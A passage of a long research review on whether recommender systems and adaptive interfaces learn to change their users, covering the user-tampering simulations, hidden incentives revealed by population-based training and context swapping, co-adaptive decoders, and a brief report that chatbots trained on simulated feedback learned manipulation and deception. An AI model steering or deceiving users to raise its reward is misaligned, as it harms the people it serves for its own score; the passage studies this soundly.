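A system has no instrumental control incentive on people's interests if it changes them only as a side effect. For example, if a publisher gave its feed one point for each article shown, whatever readers did, the feed would still change readers' interests, but those interests couldn't affect its reward.

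A path shows only that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers, and the method can't measure the relative strength of incentives. In the earlier example with a horizon of 15 items, the reader's new interests would bring 1.5 extra clicks over the last five items, so the feed has an instrumental control incentive on her interests. But showing her the ten unpopular items would lose 2 clicks, so the best policy is still to serve her as she is.

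The diagram also has to be right. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines a feed whose designers reward it for the clicks a model predicts the user will make, instead of her actual clicks. If the designers build that model from past clicks, the path through her changed preferences may still be open, even though the design seems to close it, because a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the predictions.

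Kasirzadeh and Evans diagram a wanted and an unwanted path from a feed's recommendation to the same reward. On the wanted path, the feed picks an article, the reader clicks, and the click enters the record that determines the reward. On the unwanted path, the article changes the reader's interests, which the feed never observes, and the changed interests produce more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't treat the existence of the unwanted path as proof that a system uses it. They say a system "exploits" the path only if its policy sometimes recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests.

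A theorem by Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, gives a condition under which changing the user must be the best policy. It covers a simplified user with only two possible states, original and changed. A particular action changes her, with certainty, and she can't change back. The reward at each step comes from the user as she is at that step. Let r̄_original be the highest long-run average reward per step that the system can get without ever changing her, and r̄_changed the average that some policy achieves after changing her. Theorem 1 says that if

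r̄_changed − r̄_original > ε, for some ε > 0,

then at a large enough horizon H every optimal policy changes her. The intuition is that the cost of changing her arises once, while the benefit keeps accumulating. In the feed example, the averages are 0.7 and 0.4 clicks per item, the one-off cost is 5 clicks, and 5/0.3 gives the familiar 16.7 items.

In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if the system exposed him to them. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one, because by then Bob is a conspiracy theorist and his new preferences determine the score. Exposing him breaks even after two steps and is the best policy over any longer horizon.

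The number of items needed may be very large. If changing someone lost the system a million clicks and then gained it a thousandth of a click per item, it would take a billion items to make up the loss. A longer horizon can also give the system less reason to use some kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a system that counts only today's click has more reason to use it.

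### The argument and its weak points

The full argument has five premises:

1. The system can influence the user.
2. Some states of the user bring in more reward than her present one.
3. Training credits the system for reward that arrives later.
4. The system can find a strategy that moves her to a better-paying state.
5. Nothing penalises that strategy enough to cancel the gain.

If all five claims are true, the system will end up steering the people it serves. The first two are hard to deny outright, but they establish less than they seem to. The third and fourth depend on how a company trains its system, and are the most likely to be false for an ordinary feed.

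The 2021 blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* disputes Stuart Russell's claim that feeds already raise clicks by making users more predictable. It argues that people are hard to change, so any such gain would be too small to detect amid random variation and the larger gain from showing people what they already like.

At a large scale, small effects can be distinguished from random variation. If a feed shows a million items to each of two groups of readers, and one group clicks 41% of them instead of 40%, the difference is about fourteen times what chance would typically produce. A system can also increase future clicks without giving up current ones. Among items that our reader is equally likely to click today, it can favour the ones that will lead her to click more next month.

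The post also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about something they would have wanted anyway, such as a new video channel. This distinction matters a great deal when judging the result, but the system gets the same reward for a click either way. The remaining objection is about the size of the effect, which only evidence from real feeds can settle.

People with extreme views may not be the most valuable to the system. The usual story is that they are easier to predict, but *Discovering Agents* mentions this only as a suggestion, and it could well be wrong. A partisan might click reliably on one sort of story and ignore everything else, while a curious reader with twenty mild interests might click more overall.

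The argument works without the story. It requires only that some other state be worth more to the system than the person's present one, and it is very unlikely that every state she could be in is worth the same. But without the story, we can predict only that the system will push her towards whichever state is worth most to it, and that state might be harmless or even good for her.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. A reader who reacts quickly and often will therefore tend to score well on these measures. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

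The argument assumes that training rewards later gains, which does not seem to be true of many feeds. Boutilier and colleagues wrote that most practical recommenders optimised for the short term, though some companies, such as Pinterest, now count later engagement too. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2022 that systems trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift preferences so that users are easier to satisfy.

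Credit for changing people can also come from outside the algorithm. Suppose engineers build two ranking models that each optimise only for the next click. They run an A/B test, serving each model to a random half of the users for a month, and keep the one with more clicks in total. If one model happens to make readers click more readily, the extra clicks in later weeks count in its favour. Hardt and colleagues count A/B testing as a form of ex-post optimisation for this reason. But occasionally choosing between two models is a far weaker search than reinforcement learning, so it would probably steer users less. The hidden incentives that Krueger and colleagues study arise in a related way, when a training procedure gives credit for later effects that its designers meant to leave out.

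There is good reason to doubt that an ordinary feed would discover a long campaign of persuasion by chance. The feed in the first example has to show ten unpopular items before it gets any benefit. If it experiments by picking an unpopular item one time in ten, it will pick ten in a row about once in ten billion attempts. Meanwhile, readers change jobs, fall ill and have children, all of which affect what they click.

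Not all steering needs one. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a reader whose tastes move towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. Her tastes p and an item q are both arrows of length one, and her liking for the item is p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After she sees the item, her tastes point in the direction of

p + η(p·q)q,

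where η is how impressionable she is. If she likes the item at all, repeating it pulls her tastes all the way to it. With η = 0.1, a faint liking of 0.1 grows to 0.56 after 20 showings and to 0.98 after 40. Getting high ratings from such a reader is, in the paper's words, "almost trivial". A system has to find one thing she mildly likes and keep showing it, which takes no planning and hardly any knowledge of her. Real people get bored, as the paper acknowledges, and the model leaves that out.

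Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simulated recommender that learned to show users articles they seldom clicked, which earned more clicks from them later. But they deliberately chose a learning method that provably converges on the best policy, because the methods used in industry might have converged on a good policy that didn't steer users. Their result is strong evidence that steering can be the best policy in such a setting, but weaker evidence that a commercial system would find that policy.

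Some users will leave an app as its content becomes more compulsive. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user stops opening the app once she expects to be worse off for using it, and her engagement falls to zero at once. Until then, more compulsive content can keep lengthening her sessions.

Steering can be worthwhile for the system even if some readers leave. In the first example, with a horizon of 100 items, it is still worthwhile if fewer than about 40% of readers quit for good right after the ten unpopular items.

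Competition ought to make leaving easier. Hardt and colleagues prove that two competing firms are enough to reduce each firm's performative power to zero in one stylised market, where the services are interchangeable and people always choose the firm that offers them more. But the people in this model change deliberately, knowing what the change will require of them, to win a favourable decision from the firm, much as a video creator might adjust her videos to suit a ranking algorithm. Someone whose tastes shift a little each week may not notice the change, and so may not think to compare services.

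*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models services that can make themselves more addictive, which lowers the benefit of joining but makes users want to spend more time once they have joined. In the model, when attention is scarce, more competition makes services more addictive, because each platform gains by taking time from its rivals.

Another difficulty with relying on users to punish steering is that successful steering changes those users. The system loses 100 points only once for Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories, because after that he has no complaint.

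## When a learning system finds and uses the incentive

A feed can fail to learn to change its readers even when doing so would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues use separate terms for whether an incentive exists and whether a system learns to act on it. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour it favours would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner, meaning a system in training, if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it ends up behaving that way.

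If some kinds of readers are harder to predict than others, a feed scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive them away. The incentive stays hidden if each training update depends only on whether the feed predicted the current reader correctly, because nothing then links today's article to who turns up next week. A different training procedure could reveal the incentive, even if the feed is still scored on accuracy. The feed might still not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles put people off, or because changing the readers who stay would improve accuracy more.

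Designers often hide incentives from the systems they train. For example, a model would do best on its final test if it had memorised the answers, so researchers keep the test data out of training. The incentive to memorise is still there, but the model can't act on it. Someone who doesn't know what hides the incentive could remove that protection by accident, with what looks like a routine improvement to training.

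When a learner ignores an incentive, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether training hid the incentive or the learner was too weak or undertrained to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if training revealed it.

### Two tests with a payoff in the next round

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers each round with nothing to go on. One number, call it the noisy one, always comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The other also has mean 0, but its variance is either σ² or zero. If the learner's guess for the noisy number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly 0 in the next round. (The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers, but its formal definition and its plotted results agree on this version.)

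The score is the squared error, so the best guess for both numbers is always 0. For the noisy number, guessing 0 gives an average error of 1, and guessing just over 0.5 gives about 1.25. The worse guess therefore adds about 0.25 to the error in this round but reduces the error in the next round by σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has a total error of 2 per round, while one that keeps making the worse guess has a total error of about 1.25.

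Ordinary training won't find this, because after each round it nudges the guess in the direction that would have reduced that round's error, which on average is towards 0. The calculation doesn't include the reduction in error that comes a round later.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current move and the one before.

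| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |
| Defect | −½ | −1 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, whatever the previous move was. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so training was supposed to count only the current round, and a learner passes the test only if it defects. Cooperation, though not wrong in itself, stands here for any action that gives up some reward now to improve the conditions the system will meet later, such as showing unpopular articles in a feed to change a reader.

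Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests.

### How population-based training brings back the future

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method that trains many learners side by side and periodically copies the successful ones. It is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer procedure adjusts how the learners inside it learn. Each learner trains as usual for an interval of T rounds, and then the outer procedure does three things:

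1. It scores every learner, in these tests by its result in the last round of the interval.
2. It overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including what they have learned as well as settings such as the learning rate.
3. It makes small random changes to everyone's settings.

Learners trained this way in large populations often failed both tests, although the score was the same as before. Failures were more common when the interval was shorter, because the outer procedure had more chances to copy. They were also more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an odd learner that happens to do well over several rounds.

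One reason is that the outer procedure works on a longer timescale than the learners. Suppose one learner's guess for the noisy number drifts above 0.5. Ordinary training brings it back down, but meanwhile the other number has become trivial to predict, so the learner ends the interval with one of the lowest errors in the population. The outer procedure copies the learner before training has corrected the guess. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021) makes a similar argument about evolutionary algorithms in changing environments, where a gene survives only if it helps both its present carrier and those who inherit it.

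That can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single round. Selection then depends on only one round's reward, and defecting always earns more in a given round. The researchers suggest that a correlation explains this result. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to get the better rewards in the top row of the table.

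The paper's worked example has five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them, A, switches to defecting and earns ½, the best score, so the outer procedure copies it over another learner, B. In the next round, B earns ½ because there was no earlier defection in its place, while A earns −½ for defecting after a defection. The outer procedure then copies B over A, which changes nothing, since both defect. If the example ran one more round, both would earn −½ while the three cooperators still earned 0, so from then on copies of cooperators would replace the defectors.

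To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues tested algorithms that each had only one of the features. To test the longer timescale alone, they replaced the copying procedure with an outer loop of reinforcement learning that adjusted learners according to their total reward over the last T rounds. These learners sometimes cooperated, but only when T was greater than 1.

For the correlation, they used Q-learning without any outer procedure. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Here it gave no weight to future rewards, had no record of its previous move, and chose at random one time in ten. If the previous move were cooperation half the time and defection the other half, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, so the learner would defect.

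But when a learner has been cooperating for a while, nearly all its rewards for cooperating come from the top row, where each is 0. An occasional random defection earns ½, which raises the estimate for defecting until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. The learner then defects repeatedly, earning −½ each time, until the estimate for defecting falls and it goes back to cooperating. In three of the first five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Ten of 30 runs, including those first five, failed. The failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

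This failure occurred only when the researchers started each learner with an invented memory of losing half a point by defecting twice in a row, and treated the first round as if it followed cooperation. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result is therefore weak evidence that Q-learning tends to act for the future, but it shows that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee a myopic system. Anyone who relies on myopia to keep a feed from steering its readers has to check the whole training process, including how people choose between trained models.

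### Moving learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. It uses N learners and N separate copies of the environment, and each learner moves to the next copy after every round. If N is larger than the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection step. Any improvement a learner makes to an environment therefore benefits the learner that arrives after it.

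In the dilemma, cooperating now takes half a point from a learner and gives a full point to a competitor. The outer procedure ranks learners against each other, so both the loss and the competitor's gain count against the learner. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it improved results on the prediction test in the same way. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with selection after every round, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%. Q-learning, with the same favourable start as before, passed in every run.

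For this to work, the copies must not influence each other, and an action that is good in one copy must be good in the rest. Both conditions hold in the dilemma by design. A real service would have to rotate its models between separate groups of readers, but readers in different groups talk to each other and have different tastes.

### A feed with an audience that drifts

A third experiment used the simulated feed that illustrated changes in interests and loyalty in earlier sections. The feed has ten kinds of reader and ten kinds of article. In each round the simulation draws a reader, more often from the more loyal kinds, and a small neural network picks the article at the top of her feed. The reader then clicks an article according to her interests, and the simulation scores the network on how accurately it predicts these clicks. Being shown a topic raises her interest in it slightly, and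 the simulation then scales her interests back to a fixed overall strength. Interest in one topic therefore grows at the expense of the others, which makes her clicks easier to predict.

The researchers trained 20 learners at a time, with or without a copying step after every ten rounds, and repeated this in 20 trials. Both versions used the same random seeds, and all 20 learners started with identical audiences. The copying step made accuracy improve faster and reach a higher level. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and left those interests further from where they started. After a few hundred rounds, the audience typically had only one kind of reader left.

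Faster drift could be a by-product of faster learning, because a feed that finds its readers' favourites sooner also starts reinforcing them sooner. It is therefore more informative to compare the two versions at equal accuracy. Feeds with copying had changed their readers more than equally accurate feeds without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could pick up the incentive that copying revealed.

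If that is right, a test on a weak model could give false reassurance about a stronger one. But the 60% figure is specific to this toy environment, and the pattern may be too. The results held only when the audience started out evenly mixed and its composition shifted faster than individual interests did. The researchers conjecture that a change in interests alters the prediction task itself, so selection can exploit it only if it happens gradually.

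Context swapping had worked in two environments that hardly resemble a feed, but it didn't help in this one, which resembles a feed slightly. With copying, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far readers changed, and without copying it mainly interfered with learning. The 20 audiences start out the same but diverge, so the best article for one may be wrong for the next, and a learner that moves between audiences every round can't fit any of them well.

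The two versions of the simulation differed only in training method, and that difference was enough to produce more drift. The A/B tests in the last section resemble a slow, crude version of the copying step. How much drift they add among real readers depends on how easily people change, which a toy model cannot establish.

### Polarise first, please later

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn to change its users when doing so increased clicks. They did not hide this incentive, and trained the recommender to maximise clicks over 30 recommendations, with so little discounting that the last click counted about 97% as much as the first.

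They call changing the user for the sake of later reward *user tampering*. It is "learnable" if the system can influence the user's interests and doing so would increase its expected reward. Despite the name, learnability doesn't depend on whether a particular training method would find the strategy, so it is close to what Krueger and colleagues mean by an incentive being present. A system "exploits" user tampering if its policy differs from the one it would have learned with users it couldn't influence, which roughly means that it pursues the incentive.

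The simulation has three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing, and five users with these initial chances of clicking on an article from each:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

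Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the mirror image. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the effect, in much simplified form, from research suggesting that a lot of content from the other side can harden people's views. They capped click rates at 75%, because a user who clicked on everything from her own side seemed unrealistic. (An appendix to the paper puts the cap at 100%.)

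The recommender's record consists of six numbers: how many articles it has shown the user from each source, and how many of those the user clicked. The record doesn't include the user's politics.

To see why tampering might increase clicks, suppose the factor is always 1.2. Showing the strong left user only left-wing articles produces 12 expected clicks from 30 recommendations. Showing her four right-wing articles first produces only 0.4 expected clicks, but raises her click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to the cap. The other 26 recommendations then produce 19.5 expected clicks, for a total of 19.9. In practice, the recommender also has to use some articles to identify what type of user she is.

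Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, drawing one of the five users at random for each episode, and then ran the resulting policy 10,000 times with each user. In the first quarter of an episode, it showed the two left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which amounted to profiling them. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. By the second half these users were more firmly left-wing, and it showed them mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

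The policy served the centrist's existing tastes. Nothing the recommender showed her could change her views, because the rule that hardens people's views applies only to left-wing and right-wing users. She therefore serves as a built-in control. The policy showed unpopular articles only to the users they would change, which is hard to explain as clumsy exploration. The three phases also appeared with users outside the training set, including one who clicked half of all left-wing articles and 5% of the rest.

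The learned policy earned about as much reward as a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training kept converging on the unsafe policy through several rounds of retraining, even though a policy that doesn't rely on polarising users would have done about as well.

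But the baseline can polarise users too. In its ten random recommendations, a left-wing user sees on average more than three right-wing articles, and with a factor of 1.2 three are enough to raise a click rate of 40% to 69%. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention that such a policy may make a few polarising recommendations by chance. The baseline therefore gets part of the benefit of tampering without having learned to tamper, so a company can't use the comparison to work out how many clicks it would lose by leaving its users' views alone.

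The strategy also depends on the rule that the researchers wrote for the simulated users. If reading the other side made them more moderate, the same algorithm would gain nothing from the unpopular middle phase. The more general result is that a standard algorithm, with only a record of clicks, can find an indirect way of changing users and learn which users it works on. The experiment is much weaker evidence of what commercial feeds do, because an episode has only 30 steps, there are only three possible actions, and nothing else in the users' lives affects their politics. The paper suggests relaxing several of these limits and repeating the test with the deep reinforcement learning that industry uses. Carroll and colleagues also got recommenders to shift simulated preferences in their 2022 paper. Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that most of the known fixes for reward tampering, in which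 a system interferes with its own scoring, don't work against tampering with users.

### Users with habits, and users made of text

Researchers have since given the simulated user more of a mind. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model a user who is also a learner. She values each action at

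βQ_plan + (1 − β)Q_habit,

where Q_plan comes from thinking ahead about the consequences, Q_habit comes from what has been rewarding in the past, and β sets the balance between the two. She can pursue activities that are good for her, do nothing much, or open the app. A short session turns into a long one half the time, and long sessions have unpleasant after-effects.

Their baseline recommender earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. They ran it 200 times for each type of user, with 100,000 steps per run. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up addicted by the researchers' definition, meaning they kept choosing short-term rewards over the best long-term plan. Users for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left the platform, and few users settled into moderate use.

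That recommender is a bandit algorithm. It tracks how well each kind of content has been doing lately, but it doesn't plan or model how the user will develop. The user forms the habit through what she learns about the app. So when users learn too, the fourth premise of the argument in the last section, that the system must find a strategy for moving the user, is easier to satisfy than it seems. The paper acknowledges that its model has synthetic users and no social life, and "addicted" describes a pattern of choices, not a diagnosis.

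Users can limit how much a recommender changes their opinions by clicking less. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a simulated user who clicks less and less over time ends up with opinions closer to her original ones than a user whose clicking never changes, because recommendations she doesn't click don't affect her opinions. She eventually gets nothing from the service, but in the model she is still better off if she values keeping her own opinions enough.

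Other work calculates the best long-term policy directly, without learning. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) treats recommendation as a control problem with an infinite time horizon, in which the feed influences opinions that also spread between users. When the penalty at each step is a quadratic that is positive for every departure from the target, standard theory applies and the problem is well behaved. The paper examines when the same set-up instead produces pathological opinions. A related paper, *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), cites earlier findings that feeds tuned purely for engagement push users towards extremes, which in turn raise engagement. Any harm in these models comes from the objective, so a better learning algorithm would only produce it sooner.

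The newest simulated users are language models that researchers prompt or train to respond as a person would. According to *SimUSER* (2025), earlier simulations of people talking to recommenders often relied on fixed rules and scripted dialogue, so they lacked the variety of real interactions. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender against a language model that stands in for the user. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in the user's history to one star, the simulator's predicted interest in related items fell sharply. They also let recommenders interact with the simulator for ten turns and compared the total reward. A recommender could earn a higher total by fitting the simulated user better or by building up a history that makes her more receptive, so the total doesn't show which of the two it has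 learned.

The evidence of steering is more direct for chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception.

How far any of this applies to people depends on how well the simulator imitates them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, cite a growing body of work on the great promise of optimising language models with simulated users. But *PRISM-X* (2026), which tested both real and simulated users, found that the simulated ones were more sycophantic and more alike than the real people, and that their feedback developed differently over several turns. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) also cites several studies in which simulators behaved quite differently from human users on some tasks.

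Errors of this kind could make a system look more or less harmful than it is. Simulated users who are too agreeable may reward flattery that real people would find tiresome, so the trained system will look more manipulative than it would be in use. If the simulated users are too alike, they may not include the few people on whom a harmful strategy would work, and the system will look safer than it is. *PRISM-X* notes that a model can behave differently after release without any deception, simply because real users behave differently from simulated ones.

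## Interfaces and users that adapt to each other

The simulated users in the last section changed according to rules that researchers wrote. Engineers who design prosthetic limbs, typing aids and other assistive devices work with real people, who learn to operate a device while it adapts to them. The engineers usually want users to learn in this way.

Many of these devices contain a *decoder*, an algorithm that turns signals from the body into commands. For example, a decoder might turn electrical activity in a person's forearm muscles into cursor movements. She watches the cursor and changes how she tenses her muscles, while the decoder adjusts to her signals. Engineers call this mutual adjustment *co-adaptation*.

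### Skill as a change in the user

*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) compares controlling a neural interface to riding a bike, which people can do again quickly once they have learned. In experiments, non-human primates improved with practice on an unchanging brain interface and rapidly regained those improvements each day. A person who had learned to move a cursor with brain signals could later add a mouse click without getting worse at moving the cursor.

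Neither the user nor the interface can easily do all the learning. Mastering a fixed interface can take days of practice, and over 40% of people with upper-limb prostheses give them up, partly because they are hard to use. But in a study of 168 beginners using an adaptive brain interface, 22% never gained efficient control, possibly because they couldn't produce signals that the decoder could use.

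Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation can't outperform the best fixed decoder combined with the best learning by the user. But designers rarely know the best decoder for a particular person in advance. In the simulations of *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, the same user reached more efficient control, and settled into it sooner, with an adapting interface than with a fixed one.

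*X2T* (2022) tested whether people adapt to a typing interface that learns from their feedback. The researchers trained and evaluated the interface on input that users had produced while typing with a default interface, then compared the results with those from input meant for X2T. The interface worked better on the input meant for it, so users had adapted their style to X2T in particular. This made them easier to serve without changing what they wanted to write, and they would presumably welcome it, since they were trying to type. The maker may gain too, because skill with one interface can be a reason not to switch to another.

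### A bar that two players control

In co-adaptation, the person and the machine may also want different things. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied this with a very simple task. Each participant moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The height of the bar depended on her position h and on a number m that the machine chose and she couldn't see. Her cost was

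c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125,

and the machine's was

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm.

The person would do best at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine at h = 0 and m = 0, so each one's best result depended partly on the other's action. The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people recruited online, and gave the machine a different learning rule in each.

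In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly adjusted m in the direction that lowered its own cost, treating her current position as given. The researchers tried seven speeds. At the slowest, m stayed fixed at −0.2 and people settled near the *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. At the fastest, the machine matched her position at once (m = h), and people settled near a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one side leads, knowing how the other will follow. The person was the leader, so the faster machine left her better off.

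In the second experiment, the machine used a policy that set m from h. It added a small constant to the policy in one of every two trials, measured how the participant's position changed, and chose a new policy that would be best if the participant kept reacting that way. Theory predicts that this process ends when each side correctly expects how the other will react. People's results moved towards that point, which was better for them and worse for the machine.

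In the third experiment, the machine varied the slope L of the policy m = Lh. It tried two slopes in consecutive trials, compared its costs after the person responded to each, and moved L in the direction that lowered its cost. Over ten rounds, the results shifted towards the machine's optimum, and its final costs were not significantly above the minimum.

The table gives the predicted end point for each rule and the costs there, which follow from the two formulas.

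| Machine's rule | End point (h, m) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep m fixed | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Match her position at once | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimate her reactions and respond | (0.28, 0.37) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjust the policy by its results | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |

Substituting m = Lh into the person's cost shows how the last rule draws her in. The terms in h² are always positive, and the only other term that depends on her position is

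(2/15 − 22L/75)h.

When L is 1, this term is −0.16h, so moving a little to the right shortens the bar, and her best position is 0.2. When L is 5/11, the term disappears. Any move away from the centre then makes the bar taller, so she stays at 0, the machine's target position. She is responding correctly to the bar she sees, but the machine has changed which position makes the bar shortest.

Participants in the third experiment started near the second row of the table. At the machine's optimum, their cost is 20% higher than in that row. The bar on the screen is only about 10% taller, because it showed the square root of the cost. Participants are still better off than with a machine that never moves.

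The machine only had to compare its own results after people had reacted, much as a company does when it A/B tests two feeds. It needed no information about what people wanted. The second rule used an estimate of people's reactions, but it left the machine worse off than matching their position did. So a system that can predict how people react won't necessarily benefit from influencing them.

Participants' preferences didn't change: the researchers told them to keep the bar small, and they tried to do so throughout. A safeguard that checked only whether users still wanted the same things would miss this kind of influence. Each session lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't test whether people behaved differently afterwards. The results of such a test would be hard to interpret anyway, because people don't do this task outside the experiment.

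Other controllers do estimate what the person is trying to achieve. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes one that uses a person's movements to infer how much she cares about following a target. Ten participants switched between active and passive phases as instructed. The estimate rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped rapidly when they were passive. An assistive device that works this way might easily produce a low estimate for someone who cares but is tired.

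### How fast a decoder should learn

Madduri had 14 people follow a moving target with a cursor controlled by tensing their forearm muscles. Each did 16 five-minute trials, with decoders that differed in how fast they adapted, how strongly they were penalised for "effort", and their initial settings. All 14 people's muscle activity changed during trials, and they followed the target better in the second half of the session than in the first.

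With the fast decoder, people made larger errors and improved less within a trial. Estimates of how they controlled the cursor also changed less, perhaps because the decoder changed before they could learn to use it. But a slow decoder isn't always better. In another muscle-control task, *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system* found that adaptation was slow and incomplete when the machine adapted weakly. Stronger machine adaptation sped up the process but amplified noise, which increased errors.

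The effort penalty affected how much of the work the user did. In Madduri's model, E describes how strongly the user's muscles respond to what she sees, and D how strongly the decoder converts muscle activity into movement. Both sides try to reduce the tracking error, but each also pays a penalty for its own effort. In a version with a single number for each, where perfect tracking requires DE = 1, their costs are

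(DE − 1)² + λ_E E² for the user, and

(DE − 1)² + λ_D D² for the decoder.

The user and decoder settle where the derivative of each cost is zero, which gives λ_E E² = λ_D D². If both penalties are 0.01, E and D are both about 0.995 and the cursor makes 99% of the required movement. If the designer raises the decoder's penalty to 0.04, D falls to 0.7 and E rises to 1.4. The cursor still makes 98% of the movement, but the user's muscles respond about 40% more strongly. In the experiment, too, changing the decoder's penalty changed the user's effort without changing performance.

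Samuel Burden, who worked on both the bar task and the muscle study, suggests in Gillam (2026), *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, that a rehabilitation interface could help patients by drawing out muscle activity that is hard to produce on command. Meta, whose Neural Band reads muscle signals at the wrist, partly funded the research, which has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In a consumer product, the manufacturer would choose the penalty, and a user who judged the product by how well the cursor followed her might not notice that she was working harder than necessary.

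Waggoner (2026) disputes how much the experiment shows about the users in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*. The experimenters estimated each user's control strategy by fitting a line that relates what was happening on the screen to her muscle activity. But the decoder also affects what happens on the screen. Suppose a user always ignores small errors and reacts strongly to large ones. As the decoder improves, she sees fewer large errors, and the fitted line gets flatter. She appears to have learned to react less strongly, although her habit is the same. Waggoner also proves that a user whose strategy changes can produce the same estimates as one whose strategy doesn't.

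The finding that people performed worse with the fast decoder still holds despite this objection, but the claim that they adapted less is weaker. The muscle recordings give some independent evidence of learning, because the direction of movement for which each muscle was most active also shifted, and smaller errors alone wouldn't easily explain that. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder so researchers can separate a user's response from the effects of the loop. Something similar might help with feeds, where learning and steering can produce the same graph.

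Users benefited from the slower decoder because it helped them do what the researchers had asked. The researchers didn't try to change users' preferences, and they measured learning over only one session.

### Writing with suggestions

A predictive keyboard guesses what someone is about to write, but its guess can influence what they write. An early experiment on this was *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020). *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) cites its finding that people who write with suggestions tend to produce shorter and more predictable text. A keyboard scored on accuracy would benefit from this, whether or not anyone designed it to. People may accept "see you soon" because it is less work than typing something more specific, so the finding doesn't show that the suggestions changed what they wanted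 to say.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o on 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote at least 50 words in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, as well as an email asking for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write with or without suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept with the Tab key.

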